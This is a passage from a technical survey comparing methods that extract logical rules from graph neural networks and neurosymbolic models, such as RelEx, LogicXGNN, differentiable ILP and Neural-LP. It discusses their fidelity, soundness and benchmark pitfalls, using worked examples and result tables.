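*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) finds the edges that matter to a prediction about one node. It samples connected pieces of the graph around the node, runs the original model on each piece, and trains a small graph network to approximate the model's outputs. It then learns a *mask*, a set of weights on the edges, that preserves the predicted class while keeping as few edges as possible.

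RelEx needs only the model's outputs, while GNN-Explainer also needs the model's gradients, which measure how the output changes when the input changes slightly. RelEx can therefore explain models that have no usable gradients, including one built from weighted logic rules.

A mask marks particular bonds in a particular molecule. Unlike a rule, it has no variables, so it cannot be applied to another molecule.

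Zhang and colleagues tested RelEx on an artificial graph made of trees and grids, where they knew which edges should matter, and on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. *Infidelity* measures how badly the mask predicts the change in the model's output when edges are removed, so lower is better. AUC ROC measures how well the mask picks out the correct edges, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUC ROC, trees and grids | Infidelity, trees and grids | Infidelity, MUTAG |
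|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.435 | 0.120 | 0.0588 |
| Relational Anchors | 0.507 | 0.111 | 0.0601 |
| GNN-Explainer | 0.567 | 0.089 | 0.0556 |
| RelEx, graded mask | 0.547 | 0.089 | 0.0566 |
| RelEx, all-or-nothing mask | 0.587 | 0.088 | 0.0557 |

RelEx and GNN-Explainer perform about equally well, which is a good result for RelEx because it needs less information. But even the best mask was only slightly better than guessing at finding the correct edges, which the infidelity scores alone would not have shown.

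In the paper's molecular examples, RelEx also explains predictions about individual atoms. For one carbon atom, it marked the six-membered ring that contains the atom. This is sensible, but it does not explain why a compound causes mutations.

### Two data sets with similar names

Results on "the mutagenicity data" may refer to either of two collections:

| Usual name | Compounds | Used in |
|---|---|---|
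| MUTAG or Mut188 | 188 | work on deep relational machines; *RelEx* |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | most recent work on rules for graph networks |

The names and citations of these datasets are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues credit MUTAG to a 1991 paper by Debnath and colleagues on aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, credit the larger Mutagenicity collection to the same paper. The fidelity of 0.96 for local rules on Mut188 and the fidelity of 81% for global rules on Mutagenicity concern different molecules, networks and kinds of explanation.

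The difference also affects which explanations are plausible. Every compound in MUTAG is a nitro compound, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate its two classes, although the number or position of such groups might. In the larger collection, their presence can be informative. This matters because researchers often take it as a good sign when an explanation highlights a nitro group, which chemists associate with mutagenicity.

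*XGNN* (2020) generates graphs that a network assigns to a chosen class. The paper reports that MUTAG has no known correct explanations. Some of the generated graphs contained carbon rings and nitro groups, but these graphs may not represent real compounds because the method's only constraint was a limit on the number of bonds per atom.

### Rules built from pieces of graphs

Several methods produce logic rules for a whole graph network rather than masks. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which groups many local explanations into concepts and learns a logical formula over them. GraphTrail (2024) also learns formulas over concepts. Both methods show the user a typical *subgraph*, or piece of a graph, for each concept.

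Geng and colleagues found that this last step can fail badly. In one case, GraphTrail had a fidelity of 66% on Mutagenicity, but none of the subgraphs in its explanation was chemically possible because of a programming error. The code matched a list of atoms to a list of positions in the subgraph by order, but the two lists were not always in the same order. The formula's fidelity was unaffected because GraphTrail calculated it before drawing the subgraphs.

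Their own method, LogicXGNN, builds its predicates from subgraphs that occur in the training data:

1. For each node, record the shape of the surrounding graph, out to the distance from which the network gathers information.
2. Use a decision tree to find which of the network's internal values best separate the predicted classes, and turn each of these values into true or false at every node.
3. Treat each combination of a shape and a pattern of true-or-false values as a predicate. It is true of a graph if at least one node matches it.
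4. Learn a second decision tree that predicts the network's output from these predicates, and read the rules from its branches.
5. Learn further trees that describe the predicates in terms of the original inputs, such as the type of the central atom.

In a small example, the final rule assigns a graph to class 1 if some node has exactly two edges, and to class 0 otherwise.

Geng and colleagues compared the methods by *data-grounded fidelity*, which measures how often an explanation, applied in the form shown to the user, matched the network's prediction on held-out graphs. If the rules for both classes applied, or neither did, the answer counted as wrong. They weighted the classes so that the larger one did not dominate the score. BAMultiShapes is an artificial data set, and BBBP covers whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain.

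| Method | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | 31.1% | 39.0% | no rules found |
| GraphTrail | 79.8% | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| LogicXGNN | 82.7% | 81.4% | 85.3% |

GraphTrail scored 50.0% on BBBP because its rules put every molecule in the same class. The rules relied on impossible subgraphs that no molecule contained. On Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN has a substantial lead of about 15 points, but the comparison favours it somewhat because the older methods had to rely on one typical subgraph per concept, while LogicXGNN could use general descriptions. Geng and colleagues also reported LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths, which can make its score slightly too high.

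The correct rule for BAMultiShapes is known. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. LogicXGNN recovered the complete rule with a tree of depth 10, whereas the older methods found nothing comparable. Yet GraphTrail's fidelity was only about three points lower, so here too the fidelity scores barely reflected a difference that was clear from checking the rules themselves.

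A later paper, *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), argues that some of LogicXGNN's predicates remain hard to interpret on Mutagenicity. Its method, TreeX, uses specific subgraphs as rule conditions and weights each rule by how much it adds to the network's score for a class. On Mutagenicity, TreeX distinguishes concepts related to nitro groups from those related to amino groups (NH₂).

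Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, object that LogicXGNN's subgraphs may include details peculiar to one node. For each node, they first find a minimal set of input features that logically guarantees the predicted class, a guarantee that a typical subgraph lacks. They then use decision trees to learn general rules. They developed the method for simple graph convolution, a type of graph network with a much simpler structure than most.

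Large graphs are harder to explain in any of these ways. LogicXGNN's fidelity was 87% on discussion threads from Reddit but only 60% on social networks from Twitch, not far above the 50% that a constant answer would score. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *GnnXemplar* that methods based on recurring subgraphs fail on large graphs, where the same subgraph rarely appears twice. Their method instead selects representative nodes and has a language model write a rule in ordinary English for each. These rules lack the exact definitions that make a logical rule easy to check.

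## Networks designed so that their rules can be read off

A surrogate imitates an existing network, so the two can always disagree. The alternative is a single model that both makes the predictions and contains the rules. Compositional relational machines partly achieve this, because each unit has a logical definition. The three designs below put whole rules into the network. Training adjusts numbers attached to these rules, so a reader still has to translate the numbers into logical statements, which can also introduce mistakes.

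### Learning weights over candidate rules

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) presents differentiable ILP, a system that replaces the usual ILP search with gradient descent. Gradient descent trains most neural networks by repeatedly changing the weights to reduce the error.

The user supplies a template, which sets how many predicates the system may invent and how many extra variables each rule may have. The system then generates every rule that fits. Each rule has two conditions, and each predicate has at most two rules, so the system gives a weight to every possible pair of rules. A softmax function turns the weights w into probabilities:

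probability of pair j = exp(wⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ)

Statements have values between 0 and 1. To apply a rule, the system multiplies the values of its conditions and takes the highest product over all choices for the extra variables. Take the rule

`r(X, Y) ← p(X, Z), q(Z, Y)`

and suppose that a and b are the only objects. The value of r(a, b) depends on two choices for Z:

| Z | p(a, Z) | q(Z, b) | Product |
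|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The rule therefore gives r(a, b) the value 0.72. Suppose this definition of r has weight 2, and the only other candidate has weight 0 and gives r(a, b) the value 0. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the system outputs 0.88 × 0.72 + 0.12 × 0 ≈ 0.63. If r(a, b) is a positive example, training raises the weight of the first definition. The system repeats this kind of inference for a fixed number of steps, which allows recursive rules.

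Multiplication is one of several ways to represent "and". Taking the smaller of the two values would also work in logic, but then only the smaller value would affect the gradient. The system learned the "grandparent" relation in 96.5% of training runs when it used multiplication, compared with 61% when it took the smaller value.

To read off a program, Evans and Grefenstette keep every rule with a probability above 0.1. For even numbers, one result was

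`target(X) ← zero(X)`
`target(X) ← target(Y), pred(Y, X)`
`pred(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)`

where `succ` links each number to the next and the invented predicate `pred` means "two less than". The system had trained on numbers up to 10, but these rules work for numbers of any size.

The rules match the model closely when one definition has nearly all the probability, as happens in successful runs on data without errors. The only difference is then the model's limit on the number of steps. If two definitions had probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, both would pass the threshold and appear in the program as equals, although the model relies mostly on the first. This is more likely with mislabelled data, which tends to spread the probability over several definitions.

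Differentiable ILP solved all 20 of the small tasks that Evans and Grefenstette tried, while Metagol solved 17 and went into infinite loops on the rest. However, differentiable ILP often needed several attempts. It succeeded from every random starting point on 11 tasks, but from only 10% of starting points when the task was to recognise multiples of three. A user can run it many times and keep the result that best fits the training data.

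The system also tolerated wrong labels. With 10% of them wrong, its mean squared test error was zero on four of six tasks and at most 0.065 on the other two. Evans and Grefenstette say that traditional ILP, by contrast, cannot cope with mislabelled examples. That is true of systems that require a perfect fit, but Aleph can accept a rule that covers some negative examples.

Memory is the main obstacle for Evans and Grefenstette's system. If each of a predicate's two rules has 1,000 candidates, the system needs a million weights for that predicate alone. They limited predicates to two arguments and did not test the system on the mutagenesis data. *ANDRE* (2026) introduces a newer system that needs no rule templates. For each predicate, it learns the probabilities of using the predicate, using its negation, or leaving it out. It matches or outperforms earlier differentiable systems.

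Even an exact rule can mislead if its predicates are poorly grounded. Evans and Grefenstette also connected their system to an image network and let it learn which symbol each handwritten digit stood for. When the task was to recognise that one number came just before another, the system matched the image of each digit n to the symbol 9 − n and then used the "successor" relation. The rule correctly described the computation, but a reader would have thought it meant the opposite.

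### Rules as templates for networks

In a *lifted relational neural network*, the rules determine how the units connect. In *Lifted Relational Neural Networks*, Šourek, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2015) start with a list of weighted rules, which an expert can write or an ILP system can learn. For each example, they build a separate network with one unit for every way of applying a rule to that example's facts. All these networks share the weights, so training on one example updates the weights used for the others.

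Their illustration has two rules for recognising a foal:

`foal(A) ← parent(A, P), horse(P)`
`foal(A) ← sibling(A, S), horse(S)`

An animal called Star has two parents, Aida and Cheyenne, and a sibling, Dakotta. Suppose the family relations have the value 1 and the network is less certain which animals are horses, with values of 0.9 for Aida, 0.6 for Cheyenne and 0.8 for Dakotta. One of the activation functions that Šourek and colleagues use is the sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A unit for a rule with two conditions can then output s(first value + second value − 1):

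| Application of a rule | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Aida is a parent and a horse | s(1 + 0.9 − 1) | 0.71 |
| Cheyenne is a parent and a horse | s(1 + 0.6 − 1) | 0.65 |
| Dakotta is a sibling and a horse | s(1 + 0.8 − 1) | 0.69 |

The network takes the highest output for each rule, which is 0.71 for parents and 0.69 for siblings. If the parent rule has weight 2, the sibling rule has weight 1, and the final unit subtracts 1, the value of "Star is a foal" is s(2 × 0.71 + 0.69 − 1) ≈ 0.75. An animal with no known siblings would have a smaller network, but the parent rule's weight would still be 2.

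The rules are easy to read, but they describe the model only in combination with their weights. In another example by Šourek and colleagues, three rules predict high blood pressure:

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| `highPressure(X) ← stressed(X)` | 1 |
| `highPressure(X) ← obese(X)` | 1 |
| `highPressure(X) ← exercises(X)` | −1 |

The third rule has a negative weight, so in the network, exercise counts against a prediction of high blood pressure. Anyone who read the rule as logic and ignored its weight would conclude that people who exercise have high blood pressure.

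In a more practical demonstration, *Neural Networks for Relational Data*, Kaur, Kunapuli and colleagues (2019) gave the same learned clauses to a lifted relational neural network and to their own design, which shares weights differently among all applications of a rule. The table shows the AUC ROC in five-fold cross-validation.

| Data set | Clauses | Lifted relational neural network | Design by Kaur and colleagues |
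|---|---|---|---|
| UW-CSE | 10 | 0.923 | 0.700 |
| IMDB | 8 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Cora | 4 | 0.503 | 0.968 |
| NELL Sports | 3 | 0.741 | 0.657 |

On Cora, one network did no better than guessing and the other, with the same four clauses, was nearly perfect. The clauses alone therefore cannot explain either network's predictions.

The problem is worse when the categories in the rules are also learned. In a network for molecules, Šourek and colleagues used rules that sort atoms into unnamed groups, with a learned weight for each chemical element. A rule might require a bond between an atom in group 1 and an atom in group 2. An element can belong to a group to any degree, so the rule has no simple translation. *Stacked Structure Learning for Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (2017) describes a way to learn the rules too, by alternately adding rules and adjusting weights. These networks performed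 about as well as those with handwritten rules and were often more compact, but the meaning of their invented predicates also depends on the weights.

### Soft chains of relations

*Neural-LP* works on knowledge bases, which are collections of facts that link two things, such as a city and a country. Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, designed it to learn chains of relations that predict missing facts. For example:

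`office_in_country(Y, X) ← city_in_country(Y, Z), office_in_city(Z, X)`

A company X has an office in country Y if it has an office in some city Z of that country.

Neural-LP represents each relation R as a matrix M_R of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if R holds between things i and j. Multiplying a vector by these matrices in turn follows a chain of relations. For example, Uber is represented by a vector with a 1 in its position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the matrix for `office_in_city` moves the 1 to New York, and multiplying the result by the matrix for `city_in_country` moves it to the USA.

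During training, the right relation to follow at each step is unknown, so the model uses a weighted mixture of all of them. Suppose it puts a weight of 1 on `office_in_city` at the first step and 0.5 on `city_in_country` at the second, with the other 0.5 on a relation that has no facts about New York. The USA then has a score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A second set of weights lets the model use shorter chains. Yang and colleagues recover the rules by multiplying the weights along each possible chain, and the product is that rule's confidence.

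Choosing weights for each step requires far fewer weights than choosing one for every chain, since 100 relations form a million chains of length three. But the model then can't weight each chain independently. Suppose two chains are useful, A followed by B and C followed by D. If the model splits its weight equally between A and C at the first step and between B and D at the second, it also gives a confidence of 0.25 to A followed by D and to C followed by B, which may be nonsense.

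In its first tests, Neural-LP ranked possible answers to queries. On UMLS, a set of facts about 135 medical concepts, it placed the correct answer in the top ten 93% of the time, compared with 43% for an earlier method that alternated between proposing rules and adjusting weights. On data about family relationships, the figures were 90% and 59%. The learned chains also apply to people and companies that were not in the training data.

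### Soundness and completeness

Yang and colleagues showed how to extract rules from Neural-LP but did not establish how well the rules describe the model. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, examined this mathematically. The extracted rules belong to *Datalog*, a standard language of definite clauses whose conditions refer only to variables and named objects. For any collection of facts D, let M(D) be the facts that the model predicts and R(D) the facts that the rules derive. The rules are

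- *sound* if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D, so that the model predicts everything the rules derive;
- *complete* if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, so that the rules derive everything the model predicts;
- *faithful* if they are both.

These are stricter standards than fidelity. Rules can have 100% fidelity on a test set and still be unsound, because they might disagree with the model on other data.

Neural-LP predicts a fact if the fact's score exceeds a threshold. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the extracted rules are sound if each rule's confidence also exceeds that threshold. Rules with lower confidence can be unsound. For instance, the rule about offices has a confidence of 0.5. If the model's threshold is 0.75, that rule should be left out because it would derive facts that the model does not predict.

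Completeness is a harder problem. Uber's office in New York gives the USA a score of 0.5, which is below the threshold. If Uber also has an office in Chicago, there are two routes from Uber to the USA, and Neural-LP adds their scores:

| Uber's offices | Neural-LP score for the USA | Prediction at threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.5 | no |
| New York and Chicago | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | yes |

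No set of Datalog rules can reproduce both answers. Suppose some rules derive the fact from the two offices and never mention Chicago. If we replace "Chicago" with "New York" throughout the data, every step of the derivation still works, because the rules treat the two cities alike. But the data now contain only one office, so the rules also make the prediction in the first row, where the model does not. If the rules do mention Chicago, the same argument works with another city. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove the result with a similar example in which both steps use the same relation. The mismatch arises because Neural-LP can count the ways a rule applies, while a Datalog rule depends only on whether there is at least one.

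In practice, the sound rules extracted from a model can leave most of its predictions unexplained. Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmarks and extracted the largest set of rules guaranteed to be sound. On the benchmarks based on the knowledge bases Freebase and NELL, these rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On those based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, they typically derived between 5% and 30%. One reason is that the confidence of a chain of three relations is the product of seven weights, which would be only 0.008 if each weight were 0.5. Many predictions therefore come from adding up many weak chains, none of which passes the threshold by itself.

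Tena Cucala and colleagues' solution, *max-Neural-LP*, replaces every sum in the model with a maximum. Two routes with scores of 0.5 give max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, the same as one route, so the model can no longer count routes. The researchers proved that the rules extracted from max-Neural-LP are always faithful if the model and the rules use the same threshold.

They describe the two versions as performing about equally well. Accuracy rose on nine of the 12 benchmarks and fell on three. The table shows some of these results, along with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model finds.

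| Benchmark | Accuracy, Neural-LP | Accuracy, max-Neural-LP | F1, Neural-LP | F1, max-Neural-LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, version 1 | 44.6% | 38.0% | 23.1% | 23.5% |
| Freebase, version 4 | 57.6% | 62.6% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| NELL, version 4 | 51.1% | 65.5% | 12.3% | 60.7% |
| WordNet, version 2 | 48.4% | 26.8% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| WordNet, version 3 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

Neither version of Neural-LP is useful on the two WordNet benchmarks where accuracy dropped sharply. Half the facts in each test were false, so a model that rejected everything would be 50% accurate. The original version came close to this, finding fewer than 1% of the true facts. The new version found 8% and 4% of them but accepted many more false ones. On the Freebase and NELL benchmarks, making the model faithful reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

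### Graph networks that correspond to rules

Counting causes the same problem in graph neural networks, and similar restrictions can remove it. Take a network with one layer in which each node has a property p that is either 0 or 1. The network classifies node X as positive if

0.6 · p(X) + 0.6 · (highest p among X's neighbours) > 1

Either term alone is too small, so the network computes exactly the rule

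`positive(X) ← p(X), edge(X, Y), p(Y)`

The correspondence between the network and Datalog depends on two features of the network. Its weights are non-negative, so adding a fact can never cancel a prediction, just as adding a fact in Datalog never removes a conclusion. It also takes only the highest value among a node's neighbours, so it cannot count them.

If the second term were 0.3 times the sum of the neighbours' values, a node with property p would need two neighbours with p, and a node without it would need four. Ordinary Datalog cannot express these counts, but Datalog with inequalities can, with conditions such as Y ≠ Z. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) uses rules with inequalities for this kind of network and extends the analysis to networks that predict links by scoring pairs of nodes.

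Many graph networks take the mean of the neighbours' values instead. A mean can fall when a node gains a neighbour, so few ordinary rules can be sound. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies such networks with non-negative weights. The restriction did not greatly reduce their performance, but the number of sound rules varied widely. The search for rules that stay true as facts are added found almost none on some data sets, including one based on WordNet and one based on NELL.

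Some of the sound rules were absurd. On one Freebase data set, the networks had learned an average of 29 rules with no conditions, which assign a property to everything. Because the rules are sound, an absurd rule correctly describes the network, so the fault is in the model and not in the explanation.

### Accuracy on shared benchmarks

Few studies compare these designs with older ILP systems on the same data. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) comes close. It introduces *logical Boltzmann machines*, which convert logical formulas into restricted Boltzmann machines, the two-layer networks that Lodhi stacked to make the first deep relational machines.

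A restricted Boltzmann machine assigns an energy to every combination of values, and training gives likely combinations a low energy. To encode "x₁ and x₂", Tran and d'Avila Garcez add a hidden unit h that contributes

−h · (x₁ + x₂ − 2 + ε), where 0 < ε < 1

If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, setting h to 1 lowers the energy to −ε. Otherwise the bracket is negative, and the lowest possible energy is 0, with h = 0. The lowest energy is therefore negative only when the formula is true. They prove that any formula in propositional logic (logic without variables for objects) has an equivalent network of this kind. But the proof applies to the network before training. Training can change all the weights, so the trained network may no longer represent the encoded formulas.

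Tran and d'Avila Garcez compared this network with Aleph, CILP++ and an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine:

| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | Ordinary Boltzmann machine | Logical Boltzmann machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mut188 | 80.9% | 91.7% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| KRK | 99.6% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| UW-CSE | 84.9% | 70.0% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| Amine | 78.7% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| Choline | 69.5% | 65.5% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
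| Scop | 68.6% | 60.4% | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| Toxic | 80.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 85.0% |

The logical version had the highest accuracy on five of the seven data sets. On the first three, the ordinary machine was less than one point behind, so the encoded logic added very little there. It added between two and four points on Choline, Scop and Toxic.

Aleph's figures match those in the 2013 experiments on CILP++. In Srinivasan and Ramakrishnan's experiments, tuned Aleph was more accurate than the logical Boltzmann machine on Amine, Choline and Toxic. The deep relational machines of Srinivasan and colleagues were even more accurate on all four Alzheimer's data sets, but less accurate on Mut188.

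These comparisons are only approximate because the procedures differ. Tran and d'Avila Garcez turned some of the examples into clauses for the initial network, using 2.5% of the examples in Mut188 and KRK and 10% in the other sets. They call these clauses background knowledge, although the clauses come from labelled examples rather than general definitions of rings or functional groups. They cross-validated on the remaining examples, using five folds for UW-CSE and ten for the others.

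Dumančić, García-Durán and Niepert (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning*, asked more broadly whether systems that learn from logical facts outperform those that first turn every object into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They compared each of three ILP methods with the same kind of classifier trained on embeddings. The table gives the accuracy of each ILP method, followed by the best result for the matching classifier with embeddings.

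| Data set | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 75% / 77% | 77% / 79% | 85% / 85% |
| Carcinogenesis | 60% / 63% | 50% / 61% | 64% / 64% |
| Hepatitis | 81% / 90% | 80% / 95% | 81% / 80% |
| WebKB | 74% / 64% | 89% / 62% | 89% / 61% |

Neither approach was better overall. Embeddings did best on Hepatitis, and logical methods did much better on WebKB, a set of university web pages. The embeddings had a slight advantage because the researchers computed them from both the training and test data, leaving out only the labels.

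The study's 2019 conference version wrongly reported that TILDE, an ILP system that learns decision trees, was far better than embeddings at completing knowledge bases. In that version, TILDE ranked the correct answer first 76% of the time on a Freebase benchmark, compared with 33% for the best embedding method. Researchers at the University of Mannheim helped find the evaluation error, and the corrected figure for TILDE is 12%.

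The error came from ties. An answer's rank was one plus the number of answers with a *higher* score. TILDE gives the same score to every answer that a rule covers, and some of its rules covered almost anything, such as

`relationA(X, Y) ← relationB(X, Z), relationC(Z, W)`

Y does not appear in the conditions, so the rule accepts every possible Y. If 100 answers tie for the top score, the original formula ranks the correct one first, whereas breaking the ties at random would give it an average rank of 50.5. Embeddings rarely produce ties, so the formula inflated the scores of only the rule learner. Any evaluation that ranks the answers of a rule-based system needs to prevent ties from inflating its scores.

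Even data sets with the same name may not be comparable. "Mutagenesis" refers to at least three different tests in these studies:

| Study | Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | compound is mutagenic | ten-fold cross-validation | 91% accuracy |
| Tran and d'Avila Garcez | compound is mutagenic | ten-fold, after converting 2.5% of the examples into clauses | 96% accuracy |
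| Dumančić and colleagues | compound is mutagenic | the data set's own splits | 75% to 85% accuracy |
| Kaur and colleagues | atom belongs to a given molecule | five-fold cross-validation | AUC ROC of 0.50 to 0.99 |

Results on UW-CSE and IMDB are just as hard to compare. Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on bottom-clause features and obtained an AUC ROC of 0.868 on UW-CSE and 0.540 on IMDB. Luca and colleagues used grouped features and one hidden layer, and obtained 0.394 on UW-CSE and 0.822 on IMDB. The first network scored higher on UW-CSE and the second on IMDB, so differences in features and test procedure can matter more than differences in design.

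### Three ways to obtain rules

The table compares local surrogates, global extraction and built-in rules. The accuracy figures show what each approach gained or lost on its own benchmarks, but they cannot be used to rank the approaches because the tasks differ.

| Approach | What the rules match | How this is shown | Effect on accuracy | Knowledge required | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
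| Local ILP surrogate | one prediction, and most predictions for similar training examples | fidelity of 0.83 to 0.99 on neighbours, probably the ones used to choose the rule | none, because the network still makes the predictions | definitions of relational features; an expert's ranking is optional | about 1,300 examples |
| Global extraction with TREPAN | most of the network's predictions | fidelity of 86% to 96% on held-out examples | 1 to 3 points lower than the network | a fixed list of inputs | 20,000 examples |
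| Differentiable ILP | the model, if training settles on one definition | the final probabilities of the rules | solved all 20 small tasks; untested on molecules | templates for the rules | tasks with few objects |
| Lifted relational neural network | the model, but only together with the weights | the way the network is built | varies greatly with the rules and data | rules, handwritten or learned | 78 benchmarks |
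| Neural-LP | a small part of the model's predictions | proof of soundness | none for the model, but the rules alone miss most predictions | facts and a maximum chain length | about 480,000 facts |
| Max-Neural-LP | all the model's predictions | proof of soundness and completeness | higher than Neural-LP on 9 of 12 benchmarks, lower on 3 | facts and a maximum chain length | about 27,000 training facts |
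| Mean-aggregation graph network with non-negative weights | some of the model's predictions | proof of soundness | little loss | facts | standard knowledge-base benchmarks |
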